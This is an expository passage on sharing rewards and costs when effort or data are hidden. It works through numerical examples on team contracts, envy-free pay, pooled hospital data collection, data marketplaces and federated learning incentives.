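So far A, B and C have done the same work whatever the rule paid them. In practice, a rule announced in advance affects how hard people work, and therefore how much there is to divide.

The proportionally fair formula encourages worthwhile contributions if the group can check costs. Because it repays costs and splits the surplus in fixed fractions, each person's net payoff rises whenever the surplus does. Suppose B could spend 10 more to raise the client's payment by 16. With equal weights, A, B and C would each gain 2. If the extra work raised the payment by only 7, each would lose 1, so B wouldn't do it. Effort is harder to handle because it has no receipts, so the group can't check how much to repay.

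### Sharing the output of hidden effort

In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström proved that if a team's members can observe only their total output and divide all of it among themselves, no choice of shares will get everyone to work as hard as the team would want. A member works that hard only if they gain a full dollar from every dollar they add to the output. But an extra dollar of output raises the members' combined payments by only one dollar, so in a team of two or more, somebody gains less than the full dollar and works too little.

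Suppose a writer and an illustrator share the revenue from a book. An effort of e costs either of them e²/2. Each unit of the writer's effort adds √2 to the revenue, and each unit of the illustrator's adds 1. Their total net payoff is highest when the writer's effort is √2 and the illustrator's is 1. The revenue is then 3 and the total cost is 1.5, which leaves a net payoff of 1.5.

If the writer gets a fraction s of the revenue, another unit of the writer's effort brings the writer √2 × s, so the writer stops at that level of effort. The illustrator stops at 1 − s. The revenue is then 1 + s, and the net payoffs are

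writer: s(1 + s) − s² = s

illustrator: (1 − s)(1 + s) − (1 − s)²/2 = (1 − s)(1 + 3s)/2.

| Rule | Writer's share (and net payoff) | Illustrator's net payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.167 |
| Proportional fairness | 0.623 | 0.541 | 1.164 |
| Max-min fairness | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1.155 |
| Equal shares | 0.500 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

Even the best split loses 22% of the possible total of 1.5. The total under proportional fairness is only 0.2% lower than under the best split, while equal shares make it 3.6% lower. Equal shares also leave the writer, who is more productive, worse off than the other person, because the writer works harder for the same payment.

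When the split affects how much people contribute, it also changes the total to be divided, so a contributor can gain by taking a smaller share. An illustrator who kept all of a book's revenue would net 0.5, but would net 0.667 after giving the writer a third of it.

If the two can agree on a fixed payment before they start, they don't have to choose between fairness and effort. They can set the writer's share at 2/3 and have the writer pay the illustrator 0.083 in advance. That payment doesn't depend on the revenue, so it doesn't change anyone's effort, and each nets 0.583. Both do better than under max-min fairness, though the writer does worse than under proportional fairness without the payment.

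The loss disappears if the pair can measure who produced what. If each person is paid for their own output, the writer nets 1 and the illustrator 0.5, for a total of 1.5. This is a strong argument for paying in proportion to contribution, but it requires that total output be the sum of what each person produces and that the budget grow with it. With a fixed budget, the same rule can make people work too much. If two people split $120 in proportion to hours and an hour costs each a dollar, both will work 30 hours even when the client needs only 10 from each.

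Holmström's own remedy was to bring in an outsider. The writer and illustrator could promise the outsider all the revenue if it fell below 3, and otherwise take 1.75 and 1.25. Either would lose their whole share by slacking, so both work at the best level and net 0.75 each. The threat is hard to believe, though, because if revenue came to 2.9, the pair would want to cancel the agreement. An outsider who kept the money would also profit from their failure.

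### Contracts without envy

An employer is a less artificial outsider because it normally keeps part of the revenue. Recent papers on contracts examine how much an employer must give up to treat workers fairly, and usually define fairness as the absence of envy.

*Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) gives an example with an engineer and a designer on a project that is worth 1 if it succeeds. The payer sees only whether it succeeds and promises each worker a share of that 1. Working costs each of them 0.05. The engineer's effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points and the designer's by 25. The engineer therefore needs a share of at least 10% to make the effort worthwhile, and the designer needs at least 20%. A payer who cares only about profit offers those minimum shares, so the engineer gets less despite contributing more.

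In the paper's test for envy, the two swap shares and then each decides again whether to work. With 10%, the designer would stop working, and the chance of success would fall from 75% to 50%. Even so, the engineer would net 0.05 with a 20% share, up from 0.025, so the original contract fails the test. Raising the engineer's share to 13.3% removes the gain from swapping.

| Contract | Engineer's share | Designer's share | Payer's net | Engineer's net | Designer's net |
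|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 10% | 20% | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| No envy after a swap | 13.3% | 20% | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Equal shares | 20% | 20% | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Proportional fairness, counting the payer | 35.6% | 35.6% | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.217 |

When an extra worker adds no more to a larger team than to a smaller one, the cheapest envy-free contract sets a minimum share for the whole team, and anyone who needs more than that to make the effort worthwhile gets exactly what they need. A payer who may use unequal but envy-free shares can earn up to about 1.445 times as much as one who must give everyone an equal share.

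The net payoffs in every row add up to 0.65, so fairness here takes money from the payer without shrinking the total. The bounds on the price of fairness that Bertsimas and colleagues found concern losses to the group as a whole, not to the payer. Unlike envy-freeness, proportional fairness determines how much the payer should keep, at least if the payer counts as a contributor with equal weight and nobody has a fallback payoff. It leaves the payer with less than half of what the envy-free contract does.

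Preventing envy can become very expensive when each task goes to a single person. *Algorithmic Fair Contracts* (Castiglioni, Chen and Li, 2025) studies a payer who attaches a share of the reward to each task, under the rule that no worker may prefer someone else's tasks and shares to their own. An envy-free arrangement always exists, because the payer can give each task to whoever would do it for the smallest share and pay exactly that share. Everyone then nets zero, and nobody else would gain by doing the task at that price.

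Removing envy may mean hiring the wrong person. Suppose a task is worth 1. An expert succeeds half the time at a cost of 0.25, and a novice succeeds 1% of the time at a cost of 0.001. The expert needs a 50% share to cover the cost, which would leave the payer 0.25. The novice would net 0.004 at that share, and so envies the expert. The only way to remove the envy is to hire the novice at a 10% share, which leaves the payer 0.009. The total gain, net of the worker's cost, also falls from 0.25 to 0.009. If the novice's chance of success and cost are small enough, the payer's earnings can fall by any factor.

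Allowing a little envy solves most of this problem. The paper proves that, with n workers, the payer can get at least 1/n² of the unrestricted profit under a contract where each worker's envy would vanish if one task were removed from the envied person's list. With only one task, any contract meets that condition, so it may be too weak for anyone who takes envy seriously.

A year later, the same three researchers offered a way to keep the strict standard. *Strict Fairness at What Cost?* (Castiglioni, Chen and Li, 2026) lets the payer also hand out subsidies that don't depend on results. Giving the expert a 60% share and the novice a subsidy of 0.005 removes all envy and leaves the payer 0.195. A 51% share and a subsidy of 0.0041 do better, leaving the payer 0.241.

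Subsidies limit the loss only loosely. With two workers, the payer can always keep at least a ninth of the unrestricted profit, but the worst-case loss factor grows roughly as nⁿ with the number of workers n. Subsidies also pay the novice for doing nothing, much as equal weights paid the idle newcomer who joined A, B and C.

These contracts assume that the payer knows everyone's costs and chances of success. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, drop that assumption. They don't use proportional fairness because evaluating it requires perfect information, and percentage changes in net payoff do depend on each worker's hidden abilities. Instead, in simulated games, a payer learns by trial and error to offer every worker the same share of what they produce, with a penalty for inequality of wealth. They report more equal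 outcomes with no loss of overall performance. Equal wealth is a much cruder goal than a split that responds to costs and weights, but a payer needs less information to aim for it.

### Sharing the work of collecting data

Organisations that pool data face the same problem, but they have no employer. Each wants accurate results but would rather somebody else paid for the data, and rules may forbid them to pay one another. Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, study participants who want to estimate the same averages but pay different amounts per sample.

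Suppose three hospitals want to estimate one average from measurements with a standard deviation of 10. If they pool N samples, the expected squared error is 100/N. A hospital's burden is that error plus what it spends on collecting:

burdenᵢ = 100/N + cᵢnᵢ,

where cᵢ is hospital i's cost per sample and nᵢ is the number it collects. The costs are 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1. Working alone, each hospital would collect 10/√cᵢ samples and bear a burden of 20√cᵢ.

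| Arrangement | Samples collected | Burden 1 | Burden 2 | Burden 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 55, 39, 32 | 3.63 | 5.14 | 6.32 | 15.09 |
| Lowest total | 95, 0, 0 | 4.19 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 6.29 |
| Lowest total with nobody worse off than alone | 71, 7, 0 | 3.63 | 1.72 | 1.28 | 6.63 |
| Nash solution | 35, 23, 16 | 2.50 | 2.89 | 2.92 | 8.31 |
| Equal burdens | 41, 21, 14 | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 | 8.07 |
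| Equal gains over working alone | 14, 30, 31 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 4.48 | 9.56 |

Minimizing the total burden gives all the work to the cheapest collector, which would then do better by leaving. If nobody is allowed to lose, hospital 1 stays in the group but gains nothing from joining. The Nash solution lets all three gain, but the total burden is 25% higher.

Those gains are 1.13, 2.25 and 3.41, in the same ratio as the costs per sample. If hospital 1 takes over one sample from hospital 3, hospital 1's cost rises by 0.033 and hospital 3's falls by 0.1. The resulting percentage changes in their gains cancel only if hospital 3's gain is about three times as large as hospital 1's. Each hospital's gain equals its own cost of collecting 34 samples.

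*Egalitarian* can refer to either of the last two rows. Clinton and colleagues use the word for equal burdens, which ignores what each hospital could do alone. Kalai's egalitarian solution equalises gains. It would make the hospital with the highest collection costs do the most work, since that hospital would bear the heaviest burden alone.

If the hospitals could pay one another, hospital 1 could collect all 95 samples. Splitting the total saving of 8.80 equally would leave burdens of 0.70, 2.20 and 3.39. Hospitals 1 and 2 would prefer this to the Nash solution without payments, but hospital 3 would not.

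### Catching invented data

A plan like this has to work even when participants cheat. In the arrangement with 71, 7 and 0 samples, hospital 2 could collect nothing and still use hospital 1's data, which would cut its burden from 1.72 to 1.41. Counting submissions wouldn't prevent this, because hospital 2 could submit seven invented numbers. Since it knows those numbers, it could subtract them from the pooled average and recover the true one, while the other hospitals would be left with the contaminated average.

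Clinton and colleagues deter hospitals from inventing data or collecting too little by comparing submissions. For each hospital, the mechanism compares the average of its submission with the average of a random sample of the others' data. It then adds random noise to the rest of the others' data, with stronger noise for a larger gap, and uses these noisy data in the estimate that the hospital receives. A hospital that invents numbers without knowing the true average will probably produce a large gap and get a poor estimate. Collecting too few samples also tends to widen the gap. Clinton and colleagues set the strength of the noise so that each hospital's burden is lowest when it collects exactly its assigned number of samples and reports them honestly, provided the others do the same.

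The comparison needs enough data from other people, so the mechanism first adjusts the plan so that some participants with high collection costs collect more than they otherwise would. Participants who could do nearly as well on their own collect the same amount as they would alone and get back only their own data.

With m participants, honest behaviour is then an equilibrium in which nobody does worse than they would alone. The total burden is at most √m times the lowest total that leaves nobody worse off. The limit is 8 times that total if the planned sharing of each kind of data would benefit everyone on its own. When there is only one average to estimate, any plan that leaves nobody worse off meets this condition. The difficult cases arise when participants trade different kinds of data and nobody else has enough of the same kind to check a submission. For some costs, every equilibrium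 of every possible mechanism has a total burden of the order of √m times the minimum, so no design can remove the √m factor in those cases.

The limit of 8 is not very informative for small groups. For the three hospitals, 8 times 6.63 is about 53, far above the 15.09 they would bear by working alone, so only the guarantee that nobody does worse than by working alone is useful. When m participants have equal costs, working alone is √m times as burdensome as the best joint plan, so the limit becomes informative only above 64 participants. The same design can enforce the Nash solution or another chosen plan, keeping each participant's burden within 8 times the planned one under the same condition. It assumes that everyone's costs are public, so it addresses fabricated data but not misreported costs.

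Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, propose a simpler rule. Every pair swaps data one for one, up to the smaller of the two amounts collected, so anyone who collects nothing receives nothing. There may be several equilibria, but the one with the most data is best for everybody. If the rule can be enforced, each participant does best by reporting costs and benefits honestly.

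At that equilibrium, each of the three hospitals collects about 18 samples and holds about 55. Their burdens are 2.42, 3.03 and 3.65, all well below what they would bear alone. The total of 9.1 is higher than under the Nash solution, because with equal swaps the hospital with the highest collection costs collects as much as the one with the lowest. The rule also has no test for fabricated samples.

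### Selling data

When buyers pay for data, the collectors have money to divide again. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, describe a broker who sells samples and passes all the revenue on to the contributors. Each contributor's expected payment is

cost + (own samples / all samples) × total profit.

This has the form of the weighted formula for dividing a fixed sum, with fallback payoffs of zero and the number of samples as the weight.

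Suppose 100 samples are worth 300 to the buyers, the cheapest contributor has a cost of 1 per sample, and the next cheapest has a cost of 3. A contributor working alone could fabricate all the samples, so the broker asks the cheapest for 99 and the other for one as a check. Costs come to 102, leaving a profit of 198. Weighting by output gives each sample a profit of 1.98, so the expected payments are 295.02 and 4.98. With equal weights, the second contributor would receive 102 for one sample. Weighting by output is easy to defend in this case because the samples are interchangeable and anyone can count them.

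The broker's assignment of work determines the weights, and a third contributor who costs slightly more than the second gets nothing. The check also costs 2, the difference between the two contributors' prices. The paper proves that no mechanism with an honest equilibrium can lose less.

A larger drawback is the risk to contributors. Payments fall as the gap between the two contributors' averages widens, and buyers' prices fall by the same total, so the broker's budget always balances. With only one sample to compare against, the penalty has to be very steep to get the cheapest contributor to collect all 99 samples. In the example, the formula would pay this contributor 295 on average, but even an honest one would owe the broker money about 31% of the time, often thousands. Splitting the work evenly would make the swings about a hundred times smaller, but would raise the total cost from 102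 to 200. People who dislike risk, as most Bitcoin miners seem to, would not accept the cheaper, uneven split.

### Training a model together

In *federated learning*, several parties, such as hospitals with different patients, train one model together. Each keeps its own data and sends only updates to a central server. More data improves the model for everyone, so each party is tempted to let the others supply it.

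Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, show that contributions can settle into a wasteful arrangement when the parties' data differ. In a version of their example, two clinics each mostly see a different disease, and only 2% of a clinic's patients have the other one. One case from each clinic will usually cover both diseases. But if one clinic contributes nothing, the other has to keep collecting until it sees both, which takes about 50 cases on average. Neither clinic can do better by changing only its own contribution, so this arrangement is stable.

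A planner could assign the cheapest workable amounts of data to collect, but would have to rely on each party's report about its own data. The paper makes honest reporting the best choice by paying each party exactly its collection cost plus a constant. A party's cost after payment is then the same under any plan, so it only wants a model that is accurate enough for its own patients. For two parties, when the planner uses an approximate method to find the plan, this is essentially the only truthful rule in which a party's own report affects its payment only through the amounts collected.

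The formula resembles the proportionally fair one, but with a constant in place of a share of the surplus. With a share of the surplus, a party might misreport so that the plan collected less data, and keep part of the saving as long as its own model remained good enough. A constant removes that incentive, but the payments no longer add up to any fixed budget. The planner can recover some of the money by setting the constant below zero, as a membership fee, but the fee can't match the total cost exactly because each party's report affects that total. Somebody outside the group may have to cover the shortfall.

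The budget can balance if the group accepts rules that work in equilibrium and doesn't require honesty to be best whatever the others do. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two such rules. The amounts of data are observable, so payments can depend on individual contributions, and Holmström's result doesn't apply.

One rule adjusts payments until each party's benefit equals its Shapley value. This leads parties to contribute too much, because the Shapley value averages over every order in which the parties could join, including orders where a party joins while data are still scarce. It therefore overstates what an extra sample adds to the full group.

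| Rule | Units collected in total | Total benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 9 | 2.43 |
| No payments | 4.8 | 2.34 |
| Shapley payments | 17.7 | 2.31 |

Here the Shapley rule does slightly worse than the free-riding it was meant to prevent. A party whose data help some parties more than others can even end up worse off than if it trained alone. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the Shapley rule gave some parties reason to drop out once collecting data became moderately expensive.

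The other rule adapts a 1979 idea from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. It repays each party's cost and charges it for the data it uses, at a price equal to what a little more data would be worth to that party. With three identical parties contributing 3 units each, the repayment and the charge are both 0.09, so they cancel out. Every equilibrium reaches the largest total. If no party's data harm the others and some technical conditions hold, no party does worse than it would alone. One of those conditions is that at least three parties benefit from each party's data.

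Under this rule, a party's benefit is no longer tied to its contribution. In one simulation with unequal data, one party received 80% of its Shapley value and another 139%. The rule is also awkward to run, because each party has to propose an amount and a price for everyone's data. Alkarmi and colleagues computed the best outcome directly in their simulations and left open how real parties would find it.

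The two rules also differ when one party's data make the model worse for others. The Hurwicz rule charges that party for the harm, so the party does better by leaving. The Shapley rule may pay it enough to stay if the others' data also make the model worse for that party.
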